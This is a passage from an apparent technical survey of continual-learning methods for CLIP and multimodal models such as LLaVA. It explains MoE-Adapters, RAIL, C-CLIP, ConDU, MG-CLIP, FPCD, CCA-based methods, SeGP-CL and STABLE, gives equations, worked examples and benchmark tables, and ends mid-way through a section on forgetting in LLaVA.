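*Boosting Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models via Mixture-of-Experts Adapters* (Yu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2024) presents MoE-Adapters, a system that lets tasks share modules. (This Yu is not the author of *Select and Distill*.) MoE-Adapters adds 22 experts to every transformer block of both encoders. Each expert is a LoRA module, a design that researchers later applied to LLaVA. Each task has its own router, which sets how much each expert contributes.

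Inside a block, the tokens $x$ leave the attention layer and go to the experts. The router $R^t$ of task $t$ reads only one token, $c$, which summarises the whole input, and gives each expert a score. The system keeps the two highest scores, turns them into weights and adds up the experts' outputs:

$$W^t=\text{softmax}\left(\text{Top}_2\left(R^t(c)\right)\right),\qquad y=\sum_{i=1}^{22}W_i^t\,E_i(x)$$

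If the two best scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the other 20 experts have no influence. After each task, the system counts how often the router chose each expert and freezes the most used ones. Later routers can still use the frozen experts but cannot change them.

A separate selector decides which router to use. For each task it trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses image features and then reconstructs them. The features $f$ come from AlexNet, an older image classifier. The selector measures the reconstruction error of every task's autoencoder $F_A^t$:

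$$d^t=\left\lVert f-F_A^t(f)\right\rVert^2$$

An autoencoder reconstructs features well when they resemble its training data, so the autoencoder with the lowest error indicates the most likely task. If every error exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.065, the selector sends the image to the unmodified CLIP. The selector also has an autoencoder trained on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, to help it detect unfamiliar images.

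Yu and colleagues tested simpler versions on MTIL, the sequence of 11 datasets.

| Version | Transfer | Avg. | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all tasks | 45.0 | 57.0 | 71.5 |
| 22 experts, one router | 44.1 | 56.0 | 66.2 |
| 2 experts, 11 routers | 68.1 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| 22 experts, 11 routers, no freezing | 68.6 | 75.1 | 82.0 |
| Full method | 68.9 | 76.7 | 85.0 |

Adding experts did not help when the model had a single router. With a router for each task, two experts were enough to bring Transfer close to the original CLIP's 69.4. Using more experts, and freezing them, mainly reduced forgetting.

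The stage-by-stage results suggest that the remaining loss of zero-shot ability comes from wrong selections. Accuracy on pets stayed at 89.1% through all eight stages before the model trained on pets, as expected if the selector always sent those images to the original CLIP. Accuracy on satellite images fell from 54.6% to 44.4% as soon as the model trained on CIFAR-100, probably because the selector mistook some blurry satellite images for CIFAR-100's small photographs. When Yu and colleagues trained for 3,000 updates per task instead of 1,000, Last rose to 87.4, but accuracy on satellite images at that stage fell to 28.3%. A stronger adapter does more harm to images sent to it by mistake. Yu and colleagues also expect a single threshold to cause more errors as the number of tasks grows.

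MoE-Adapters' advantage over ZSCL, which distils from the original CLIP, depends on the order of the tasks. *DIMoE-Adapters* (2026), which continues this line of work, reports an Avg. of 74.7 for MoE-Adapters and 74.5 for ZSCL in MTIL's second, random order.

### RAIL: updating a classifier without the old data

*Advancing Cross-domain Discriminability in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduces RAIL, which places a classifier on top of CLIP's frozen image encoder and computes the classifier's weights directly by ridge regression, without gradient training.

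RAIL first passes the image vectors through a fixed random layer with 15,000 outputs, which makes images from different domains easier to separate. Let $\Phi$ hold these outputs, one row per image, and let $Y$ hold the labels, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression looks for weights $W$ that bring $\Phi W$ close to $Y$ without becoming large, and it has an exact solution:

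$$W=\left(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\lambda I\right)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Y$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Both $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ and $\Phi^{\top}Y$ are sums over images, so a new dataset only adds terms to them. RAIL stores the inverse matrix, $M=(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}$, and updates it when dataset $n$ arrives:

$$M_n=M_{n-1}-M_{n-1}\Phi_n^{\top}\left(I+\Phi_nM_{n-1}\Phi_n^{\top}\right)^{-1}\Phi_nM_{n-1}$$

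$$W_n=\left[\,W_{n-1}-M_n\Phi_n^{\top}\Phi_nW_{n-1}\;\;\;\;M_n\Phi_n^{\top}Y_n\,\right]$$

The left block of $W_n$ corrects the weights of the old classes, which should score 0 on the new images, and the right block adds columns for the new classes. The result is identical to the solution obtained by fitting all the datasets together.

For example, suppose there is a single feature, $\lambda=1$, and the old class has two images with feature values 1 and 2. Then $M_1=1/(1+4+1)=1/6$ and $W_1=(1+2)/6=0.5$. A new class arrives with one image whose feature value is 3. The update gives $M_2=1/15$, lowers the old class's weight to $0.5-\frac{9}{15}\times0.5=0.2$, and sets the new class's weight to $3/15=0.2$. Solving the regression on all three images at once gives the same two weights.

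The proof covers only the classifier. It guarantees the best ridge regression on CLIP's existing features, but those features may be poor for a given subject. RAIL also needs considerable memory, because the matrix $M$ contains 15,000 × 15,000 = 225 million numbers, more than CLIP has weights. A second version, called the dual form, replaces the random layer with a kernel, which is a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. This version is more accurate, but by default it stores the feature vectors of the training images, so it still keeps a compressed record of the old data.

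When an image's source dataset is unknown, CLIP first makes a zero-shot prediction over all class names. If the predicted class is one RAIL has not yet learned, that prediction stands. If it is a learned class, RAIL combines CLIP's scores with those of RAIL's classifier. RAIL therefore preserves CLIP's correct predictions on unseen domains. However, if CLIP misclassifies an image of a learned class as an unlearned one, the image never reaches that classifier, though such errors become rarer as RAIL learns more of the classes.

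The paper tested this on ten datasets with 1,100 classes in total and 16 training images per class. Final accuracy was 82.4% for the dual form, 70.5% for MoE-Adapters and 63.4% for ZSCL. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all ten datasets together reached only 80.1%, perhaps because full fine-tuning overfits with so few images.

### Merging modules back into CLIP

MoE-Adapters and RAIL protect zero-shot ability by sending unfamiliar images to the original CLIP. As a result, nothing such a system learns about aircraft or flowers can make it better at a task it has not seen, and even a perfect selector would only equal the original model's Transfer score. Yu and colleagues left improving zero-shot ability to future work, and the RAIL paper lists the fixed encoder as a limitation. Merging each finished module into CLIP's weights could improve zero-shot ability, but it could also damage it.

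C-CLIP, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains LoRA modules in both encoders on each new dataset and then adds half of the learned change to the weights:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+0.5\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

The system needs no router, because a single model remains after each task. LoRA alone reduced forgetting but learned the new data less well than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues therefore added a loss that connects the new model to the previous one without forcing their outputs to be equal. A batch of $N$ image-text pairs contains $2N$ items, counting images and texts separately. For item $i$, let $z_i$ be its vector in the previous model, and let $h_i$ be its vector in the current model after a further small network, a trainable projection. The loss is

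$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CKC}}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\left[\log\frac{e^{h_i\cdot z_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{2N}e^{h_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot h_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{2N}e^{z_i\cdot h_j/\tau}}\right]$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. Each item has to match its own old vector better than it matches those of other items. The projection lets the current model's vectors move as long as a single small network can map them back. Images and texts share that network, which probably favours changes that move both in the same way and so limits cross-modal drift. C-CLIP adds this loss to CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss on the new pairs.

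Liu and colleagues trained on eight captioned collections in turn, from Flickr30K and COCO to paintings, clothing and sketches. The table shows results after the last one, with recall averaged over all eight.

| Method | Image-to-text recall at 1 (%) | Text-to-image recall at 1 (%) | Zero-shot ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 8.8 | 20.9 | 67.7 |
| Mod-X | 28.2 | 27.4 | 44.2 |
| MoE-Adapters | 29.7 | 30.0 | 47.1 |
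| ZSCL | 31.3 | 30.8 | 49.6 |
| C-CLIP | 40.8 | 38.0 | 60.3 |

C-CLIP learned more than the other methods and forgot less. Its image-to-text recall on Flickr30K, the first collection, even rose from 80.9% just after training on it to 84.4% after training on the last collection. LoRA and the new loss both helped preserve zero-shot accuracy. After the first two collections, accuracy on ImageNet was 23.9% with full fine-tuning, 61.5% with LoRA alone, 45.7% with the new loss alone and 65.3% with both.

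The image-to-text scores are comparable only with others from the same paper. Liu and colleagues report 31.1% on Flickr30K and 8.3% on COCO for a ViT-B/32 CLIP model before training, whereas Ni and colleagues measured 77.7% and 50.1% for OpenAI's model of that size, so the test procedures or the original weights must differ.

MoE-Adapters lost 20.6 points on ImageNet here, although it kept nearly all of CLIP's zero-shot ability on MTIL. Its selector routes images by their appearance. Flickr30K and COCO consist of ordinary photographs, so the selector may have classified many ImageNet photographs as familiar and sent them to the adapters. L2P left every original weight unchanged, but its ImageNet accuracy also fell, to 56.0%, and its average image-to-text recall was only 19.7%.

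C-CLIP only partly addresses the objection. Training on some of the collections improved its retrieval on HaVG, a captioned collection outside the training sequence, but its zero-shot ImageNet accuracy still fell by 7.4 points.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Take Only What You Need*, tried to reduce such damage by merging smaller changes. They trained LoRA modules on aircraft images, varying the modules' rank and their location in CLIP, and measured forgetting on ImageNet. Higher ranks improved learning but increased forgetting, and placing modules only in the image encoder caused more forgetting than other placements. No single rank suited every part of the model or every task.

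Their method, CoDyRA, therefore lets training choose the rank. It writes the change to a weight matrix as a sum of $r$ simple pieces, each with an adjustable importance $w_i$:

$$\Delta W=\sum_{i=1}^{r}w_i\,B_{:,i}\,A_{i,:}$$

$B_{:,i}$ is a column of $B$ and $A_{i,:}$ a row of $A$. After each update, CoDyRA moves every $w_i$ towards zero by a small amount $\kappa$, or sets it to zero if it was already within $\kappa$ of zero. With $\kappa=0.05$, importances of 0.50 and 0.02 become 0.45 and 0, which removes the second piece unless later updates raise its importance again. A piece remains only if training on the new task keeps raising its importance. Lu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how much error on other data can rise. The bound tightens as the rank falls, but it also depends on the size of the change, so a low-rank update can still do harm if its values are large.

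### Combining experts for unseen tasks

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answer the objection more fully in *Enhanced Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models with Model Fusion*. Their method, ConDU, fine-tunes the original CLIP separately for each task and records how much every weight changed. It then merges these changes into one model. For each weight, it adds up the changes to find their overall sign and keeps the largest change with that sign. If three tasks changed a weight by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, the sum is positive and the merged change is +0.3.

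ConDU also stores a mask and a scaling factor for each task. The mask marks the weights where the task's change had the same sign as the merged change, and the scaling factor restores the average size of the task's changes. ConDU uses both to rebuild an approximate expert for any earlier task. For an image from an unseen task, it finds the learned tasks with the most similar classes, runs their experts and adds the outputs.

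The table compares these methods on MTIL. The last column is final accuracy when the model isn't given the dataset an image comes from and has to choose among the classes of all eleven datasets.

| Method | Trained parameters | Transfer | Avg. | Last | Last, dataset unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 57.8 |
| ZSCL | 149.6 million | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 77.6 |
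| L2P | Prompts only | 53.2 | 67.9 | 82.0 | – |
| MoE-Adapters | 59.8 million | 68.9 | 76.7 | 85.0 | 66.9 |
| RAIL, dual form | None by gradient descent | 69.4 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| ConDU, full fine-tuning | All of CLIP | 70.8 | 78.8 | 87.1 | 86.4 |

RAIL's scores come from Gao and colleagues' comparison. The RAIL paper tested on MTIL with only five training images per class. In that setting, RAIL's dual form scored 69.4, 72.3 and 77.9, and MoE-Adapters scored 68.9, 71.4 and 76.1.

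L2P learned the tasks almost as well as ZSCL, but its Transfer was 16 points below the original CLIP's. Freezing CLIP's weights therefore does little to preserve zero-shot ability if the system attaches prompts to every image. RAIL's Transfer is, by design, exactly the same as the original CLIP's.

ConDU is the only method in the table that improves on the original CLIP's Transfer. Gao and colleagues reported a gain of 5.5 points, but they compared ConDU's average over ten datasets with CLIP's average over all eleven. On the same ten datasets the gain is 1.4 points, and more than 40% of it comes from MNIST, where accuracy rose from 59.4% to 65.5%. The objection therefore does not apply to every modular system, but the improvement so far is small and requires running several experts for one image. MulKI, which distils from two teachers instead of merging, also improved on CLIP, reaching 70.1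 in the same comparison.

The last column shows a weakness that does not appear in standard MTIL. Without the dataset's identity, MoE-Adapters dropped by 18 points and classified none of the satellite images correctly, while ConDU lost less than a point. A likely reason for the MoE-Adapters result is that the satellite adapter learned only to tell ten kinds of land apart, not to rank their names above the class names of other datasets. The selector is a less likely cause, because it works from the image alone and so had the same information as before.

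MoE-Adapters trains 40% as many parameters as ZSCL and takes 1.58 seconds per update instead of 3.94, but it uses only 15% less GPU memory. CoDyRA trains 4.4 million parameters, about 3% of ZSCL's total, and adds none to the finished model. But the number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much a system must store. MoE-Adapters keeps its experts, routers and autoencoders permanently. For each task, ConDU's masks take one bit per trained weight, or about 19 MB when it fine-tunes all of CLIP.

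## 2025 to 2026: controlling the distance between image and text representations

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train CLIP's encoders instead of freezing them, and limit how far image and text vectors move relative to each other. Some use the modality gap as a warning that training has gone too far. Others control related quantities, such as the correlations between image and text vectors.

### What the modality gap measures

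Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, measure the gap as the average cosine distance between matching images and texts. For $N$ pairs with image vectors $u_i$ and text vectors $v_i$,

$$\text{GAP}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\cdot v_i$$

The gap would be zero if every image vector coincided with the vector of its text. CLIP is far from that. For a group of ImageNet classes, Huang, Cao and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, measured an average cosine of 0.32 between an image and its own class sentence, which makes the gap 0.68. The average cosine between an image and the wrong sentences was 0.17. (Peng and colleagues give a gap of about 0.3 for Flickr30K, but this is probably the average cosine before subtraction from 1.)

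CLIP classifies well despite the gap because its probabilities depend only on differences between similarities. Lowering an image's similarity to every text by the same amount $c$ changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{s(S_{ij}-c)}}{\sum_k e^{s(S_{ik}-c)}}=\frac{e^{sS_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{sS_{ik}}}$$

CLIP's original training therefore had little reason to bring the two regions together.

Peng and colleagues list two other causes that earlier studies proposed. One is the nonlinear functions inside the networks, which tend to squeeze each encoder's vectors into a narrow cone. The two encoders start from different random weights, so their cones point in different directions. The other cause is that images and texts carry different amounts of information. For example, a photograph contains many details that its caption leaves out.

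### MG-CLIP: stopping before the gap widens

Huang and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning widens the gap. After training on ten groups of ImageNet classes, the average cosine similarity between images and wrong sentences fell from 0.17 to 0.06, while similarity to the correct sentence barely changed. This is an improvement for the classes in training, because the margin between correct and wrong sentences grew from 0.14 to 0.25. But as the gap widened, accuracy fell on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renderings of ImageNet objects.

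The model also forgot when Huang and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding a loss that pulls each image's representation towards that of its own text. They concluded that a change in either direction is a sign of lost pre-training knowledge, and that the gap should stay roughly the same size.

Their method, MG-CLIP, relies on a pattern within each task. Early in training, similarity to the correct sentence rises. Later it levels off, and similarity to the wrong sentences starts to fall. MG-CLIP tries to stop between the two phases. During the first task it computes the average cosine with wrong sentences, $\text{neg}_e$, after each epoch $e$ (one pass through the data), and compares it with the original model's value:

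$$\Delta_e=\frac{\left|\text{neg}_e-\text{neg}_0\right|}{\text{neg}_0}$$

The number of epochs for every task is the last epoch before $\Delta_e$ exceeds 10%, with a minimum of one. For example, if the average starts at 0.172, training has to stop before the average falls below 0.155.

Short training limits what the model can learn, so MG-CLIP adds a second classifier that uses only image vectors. MG-CLIP initializes one weight vector per class to the average image vector of that class, then trains these weights for three epochs with the encoder frozen. At test time, it adds four times this classifier's probabilities to CLIP's scores.

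Huang and colleagues justify the second classifier with linear algebra. Any text vector is the sum of a part that lies in the space spanned by the image vectors and a part perpendicular to that space. The perpendicular part has no effect on the scores. The remaining parts of the text vectors may span too few directions to express the best classifier, and they prove a lower bound on the resulting error. The bound depends on the number of directions, not on the distance between the image and text regions, so text vectors could have this limitation even without a modality gap.

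The table shows results for 100 ImageNet classes in ten steps.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Average cosine with wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 75.4 | 0.172 |
| Plain fine-tuning, ten epochs per task | 72.7 | 0.058 |
| Plain fine-tuning, image classifier | 74.6 | – |
| Distillation | 75.9 | 0.172 |
| Early stopping only | 76.9 | – |
| Early stopping, image classifier (MG-CLIP) | 78.4 | 0.152 |

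Early stopping accounts for 4.1 of the 5.6 points that MG-CLIP gained over plain fine-tuning. After training on CIFAR-100, MG-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was about half a point higher than the original model's on food and pets, and 2.9 points higher on ImageNet, whose classes are closer to those of CIFAR-100.

### Null-space projection: leaving old outputs unchanged

Early stopping limits the amount of training but not the direction in which the weights move. Peng and colleagues' method, FPCD (called GNSP in an earlier version of the paper), restricts the direction by permitting only weight changes that have almost no effect on how the model processes images from earlier tasks.

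A layer multiplies its input features $X$, with one row per input, by a weight matrix $W$. Changing the weights by $\Delta W$ changes the output by $X\Delta W$. If $X$ contains the features of the old images, the layer's output for those images stays the same when $X\Delta W = 0$, which means that every column of $\Delta W$ lies in the null space of $X$.

Suppose one old image has the features (1, 1), and the gradient $G$ of the new task asks for a change of 3 in the first weight and 1 in the second. The matrix $P$ projects this change onto the null space:

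$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad G=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad PG=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The original change would have moved the old image's output by $3+1=4$, while the projected change moves it by $1-1=0$. For a new image with features (2, 0), the projected change still moves the output by 2, so the layer can learn from that image.

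Storing the features of all old images would take too much space, so FPCD keeps only a running sum of the matrices $X_i^{\top}X_i$, one for each task $i$ (after scaling each to the same size). This is enough to find the directions that are safe for every task, because for any direction $w$

$$w^{\top}\Big(\sum_i X_i^{\top}X_i\Big)w=\sum_i\lVert X_iw\rVert^2$$

and a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. The stored matrices take up 462 MiB, however many tasks there are.

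In practice, CLIP's features use nearly every direction a little, so almost no direction is perfectly safe to update. FPCD therefore allows updates along the least used directions, as long as their eigenvalues add up to no more than 15% of the matrix's total. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly old features use a direction. Old outputs can still shift slightly, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee the behaviour of the whole network. They train only the feed-forward layers of the image encoder, so text vectors do not move.

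The projection protects how CLIP represents images from earlier tasks, but not the rest of what CLIP learned in pre-training. FPCD therefore also distils the original model's image-text similarities on 1,000 ImageNet images. On the second task order of MTIL, the projection and the distillation had different effects.

| Components | Transfer | Avg. | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 65.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
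| Distillation | 64.0 | 72.7 | 80.7 |
| Null-space projection | 61.3 | 73.4 | 86.5 |
| Both (FPCD) | 65.2 | 76.4 | 87.6 |

Peng and colleagues also tracked the modality gap through the training sequence. For each of four datasets, they measured how much the gap varied, excluding the jump that occurs when the model trains on that dataset. The gap varied least with FPCD. With FPCD, recall on Flickr30K also stayed close to the original CLIP's, while it declined with ZSCL and GIFT despite their good Transfer scores. A method can therefore have a good Transfer score on MTIL and still make the model worse at matching images with captions. However, the evidence linking a stable gap to good recall comes from a handful of methods, which differ in many other ways.

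### Unequal drift and canonical correlations

FPCD keeps the text side fixed while the image side learns. *Preserving Cross-Modal Consistency for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) proposes training the image encoder and the text prompts in separate stages, so that one always serves as a fixed reference for the other.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Alignment for CLIP-based Continual Learning via Canonical Correlation Analysis*, argue that image representations drift more than text representations because images change greatly from task to task, whereas class prompts vary little. The distance between the two representations therefore grows. This fits the measurements of Ni and colleagues, who found that text vectors rotated less than image vectors within each phase of training.

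Their method, CCA-CL, uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical technique that finds directions along which two sets of paired vectors vary together. It starts from three covariance matrices: $\Sigma_{uu}$ for the image vectors, $\Sigma_{vv}$ for the text vectors, and $\Sigma_{uv}$ between the two. It then computes

$$M=\Sigma_{uu}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{uv}\,\Sigma_{vv}^{-1/2}$$

A singular value decomposition of $M$ gives pairs of directions, one for images and one for texts. The singular values, called canonical correlations, lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly the image and text representations are correlated along each pair. If each image and text vector had only one entry, with variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 3, then $M$ would be $3/(2\times3)=0.5$, the ordinary correlation.

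Covariances are averages over examples, so CCA-CL can update them with each new task without old images. For vectors of 512 numbers, the three covariance matrices contain about 786,000 numbers, however many images they summarize. CCA-CL compares images with texts in the subspace that CCA finds and does not change CLIP's parameters. An extension first applies a random nonlinear transformation to capture relations that a linear method would miss.

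*PI-CCA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains both encoders with LoRA and uses canonical correlations to limit changes in their alignment. It stores a summary of the original model's alignment, called a certificate. With the recommended settings, the certificate contains the 64 largest correlations and a compressed description of the matching image and text directions, about 33,000 numbers in all. During training, PI-CCA computes the same quantities from recent batches and penalises departures from the certificate. A further penalty keeps the text directions stable when the wording of a prompt changes.

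The directions are necessary because the correlations alone cannot reveal cross-modal drift. If training rotates all image vectors by a matrix $A$ and leaves the text vectors unchanged, $M$ becomes $AM$, which has the same singular values. The rotation changes the image directions, so the second penalty can detect it. However, this penalty cannot detect a rotation within the stored subspace, because it compares whole subspaces and such a rotation leaves the subspace unchanged. On eight captioned collections, image-to-text recall at 1 was 48.6% with the full method, 46.3% without the penalty on correlations and 45.9% without the penalty on directions.

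CCA first subtracts the average image vector and the average text vector. The certificate therefore contains no information about the modality gap, the distance between the centres of the image and text regions, so preserving the certificate does not ensure that the gap stays the same. PI-CCA also updates the certificate slowly during training, so small changes can add up over a long sequence.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of nearly 1 between the size of the change in the directions and the loss of accuracy. They compared different settings of their own method, including learning rates and adapter sizes, which can affect both the directions and the accuracy.

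### Drift near the boundary between old and new classes

The methods so far protect the whole space or large parts of it. He, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation*, found that harmful drift is concentrated in images that lie between old and new classes. They recorded the probabilities a model gave to old images before and after training on a new task. The further an image had been from its own class sentence, the more its probabilities changed. The pattern appeared on several datasets and also in models trained with ZSCL.

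Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Let $m$ be an image's similarity to its old class minus its similarity to a new one, and let $P$ be the probability of the old class when these are the only two choices. For a small change in $m$,

$$\Delta P\approx\frac{1}{\tau}\,P(1-P)\,\Delta m$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when the two classes are equally likely and 0.0099 when $P$ is 0.99, so the same change in similarity has 25 times the effect at the boundary. He and colleagues argue that boundary images also move more, because they share visual features with the new classes and so respond more strongly to the new training. Their plots of cosine distances on CIFAR-100 support this. Boundary images moved away from their old class sentences and towards new ones, while images near the core of an old class stayed in place.

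SeGP-CL makes test images for this region from the new task's data. For each old class, it picks the five new images most similar to the class sentence. It then alters their pixels by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255 to bring the images closer to the old class's sentence and stored average image vector. The current model has to match the previous model's old-class probabilities on these altered images.

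The next table compares this with distillation on other images. The figures are differences, in percentage points, from plain LoRA training on CIFAR-100, which ended at 77.0%. All rows except the first use the same number of images.

| Images used for distillation | Accuracy on new tasks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All images of the new task | −2.8 | +1.5 |
| Random images of the new task | −2.7 | +1.5 |
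| Generated images of old classes | −3.8 | −3.5 |
| New images most similar to old classes | −1.4 | +3.1 |
| The same images, slightly altered (SeGP-CL) | −0.5 | +5.8 |
| Real images of old classes | −0.8 | +7.0 |

Using the altered images gave results within about a point of using real old data. Generated images did poorly, although GIFT succeeded with far more of them. Stable Diffusion's output also probably looks little like the tiny photographs in CIFAR-100.

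SeGP-CL also preserves the similarities between each new class sentence and its ten nearest neighbours among the other sentences. Without this penalty, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped from 84.6% to 84.2%, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 67.6% to 62.4%. Preserving these similarities therefore matters for zero-shot ability, even when it barely affects accuracy on the tasks in the sequence. MG-CLIP scored 80.6% and 67.3% on the same two tests.

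### STABLE: limiting how far the weights move

Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, prove a limit on how much an old prediction can deteriorate. An image's margin $\gamma$ is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The proof assumes that, close to the weights $\theta^{*}$ at the end of the previous task, no class score changes by more than a constant $C$ times the distance the weights have moved. The correct class can then lose at most $C\lVert\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert$ and a rival can gain at most the same amount, so

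$$\gamma(\theta^{*})-\gamma(\theta)\le 2C\lVert\theta-\theta^{*}\rVert$$

If $C$ is 0.5 and the weights have moved by 0.1, no margin can have shrunk by more than 0.1. An image that had a margin of 0.15 is still classified correctly, but one that had a margin of 0.05 may not be. The bound therefore offers the least protection near class boundaries, where He and colleagues found the most drift. It applies to CLIP because CLIP's class scores come directly from its image and text vectors.

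The assumption is the weak point because Li and colleagues estimated $C$ from score changes during training in an image-only model, rather than deriving it. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, since rotating both encoders' vectors together may change the weights a lot without changing any score.

STABLE turns the bound into a training rule. It sets a budget for the distance from $\theta^{*}$, based on the size of the updates late in the first task, and adds a pull back towards $\theta^{*}$ to every gradient:

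$$\tilde g=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+2\lambda\left(\theta-\theta^{*}\right)$$

The strength $\lambda$ rises while the weights are over budget and falls once they are back within it. This adjustment matters because the weights move fastest just after a new task begins. In image-only tests, the fixed strength that worked best on one dataset gave 56.4% accuracy there, compared with 62.3% for STABLE. The same strength gave 38.8% on ImageNet-R, where STABLE reached 73.1%.

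Li and colleagues then compared the main methods by training CLIP on ImageNet-R in ten steps. The table gives final accuracy and forgetting on ImageNet-R, followed by zero-shot accuracy on five other datasets. RAPF, a 2024 method, adds a linear layer after the image encoder and replays generated image vectors.

| Method | ImageNet-R (%) | Forgetting | Food | Pets | Flowers | Textures | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
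| Original CLIP | – | – | 88.4 | 88.0 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 64.4 |
| Plain LoRA | 64.3 | 25.7 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 52.5 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| RAPF | 80.4 | 3.3 | 47.0 | 69.9 | 32.1 | 24.8 | 23.9 |
| MoE-Adapters | 80.4 | 5.5 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 61.7 | 43.6 | 59.7 |
| MG-CLIP | 81.5 | 6.9 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 65.4 | 43.8 | 60.3 |
| LoRA with STABLE | 81.3 | 2.8 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 67.9 | 46.1 | 64.2 |
| Joint training | 86.1 | – | 88.3 | 89.8 | 68.4 | 44.8 | 63.1 |

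On ImageNet-R, the two leading methods, MG-CLIP and STABLE, score nearly the same, and both are still almost five points below joint training. This score is a poor measure of zero-shot ability. RAPF is only a point behind the leaders on ImageNet-R, but its zero-shot performance on food fell by 41 points.

The ImageNet-R column also mixes different classifiers. STABLE compared each image with the average image vector of every class and used no text, while MG-CLIP used its own combination of text and image classifiers. When Li and colleagues gave both methods the average-vector classifier, STABLE led by 81.3% to 79.6%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, STABLE's lead shrank from 4.2 points to 0.6 with the shared classifier.

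The zero-shot scores are a better test of alignment, because in those tests all methods match images with class sentences. STABLE scored no more than a quarter of a point below the original CLIP on any of the five datasets, while MG-CLIP lost about four points on cars. After training on ImageNet-A instead, the two methods scored within half a point of each other on every dataset.

### Does a stable gap cause retention?

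The gap is an average of the similarities between all images and all texts, but predictions depend on the individual similarities. A wider gap therefore does no harm if an image's similarity to every text falls by the same amount, because no probability changes. Conversely, if training swapped the text vectors for cats and dogs, the model would confuse the two animals even though the gap would stay the same.

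MG-CLIP preserves the gap between image and text representations by training for fewer epochs. Shorter training also changes the weights less and leaves less time to overfit. Either effect could explain the gain in its ablation, so the ablation does not establish that preserving the gap caused it. Preserving the gap is also not enough for good final accuracy. In the same experiment, distillation kept the gap almost exactly at its original value but ended 2.5 points below MG-CLIP because the model learned too little.

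Neither FPCD nor STABLE constrains the gap directly. FPCD protects layer outputs and image-text similarities, and the gap also stays steadier. STABLE limits how far the weights move. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps with the gap, but they did not measure it. STABLE still preserved zero-shot accuracy better than MG-CLIP after training on ImageNet-R. This suggests that a changing gap is mainly a symptom of forgetting, which makes it a warning sign that is easy to monitor without old data. To test whether it also causes forgetting, researchers would have to train two models for equally long, with equal movement of the weights, and hold the gap fixed in only one of them.

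## 2023 to 2026: what generative multimodal models lose when trained in sequence

CLIP can only choose from a list of class sentences, so its answer always has the right form. A generative multimodal model writes its own answer, and after further training it may still recognise an object but describe it in a way the test does not accept. Low scores on earlier tasks can therefore mean that the model has lost knowledge, or only that it now answers in a different form.

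### EMT: generative models as image classifiers

*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai et al., 2023) tested LLaVA and similar models as image classifiers. In its procedure, EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality), a model receives an image and a list of permitted class names and must name what the image shows. GPT-3.5 then checks whether the answer matches the correct label. The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

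The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on miniImageNet, while the CLIP model that supplied its image encoder scored 95.4% and 78.9%. Of the six generative models tested, only the smaller InstructBLIP beat its image encoder on any dataset, scoring 95.0% on CIFAR-10 against the encoder's 89.7%.

This gap, which Zhai and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, is better described as a failure to learn. LLaVA took over CLIP's image encoder unchanged but never had its text encoder, and it never learned to name everything the image encoder can distinguish. Grading may also contribute to the gap. InstructBLIP described an aquarium fish as "a picture of a fish in a tank", and Zhai and colleagues were unsure whether "dog" should count as correct for an African hunting dog.

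To test forgetting directly, they fine-tuned LLaVA for three epochs on one dataset at a time, changing either the projector alone or the projector together with LoRA modules in the language model. After LoRA training on MNIST digits, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 56.7% to 7.0%. When shown an aeroplane, the model answered "The airplane is 8."

GPT-3.5 marks that answer wrong. In an appendix, Zhai and colleagues also scored the answers by using CLIP's text encoder to find the class name closest to each one. This method counts "The airplane is 8." as "airplane".

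| LLaVA-7B, accuracy (%) | Scoring | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
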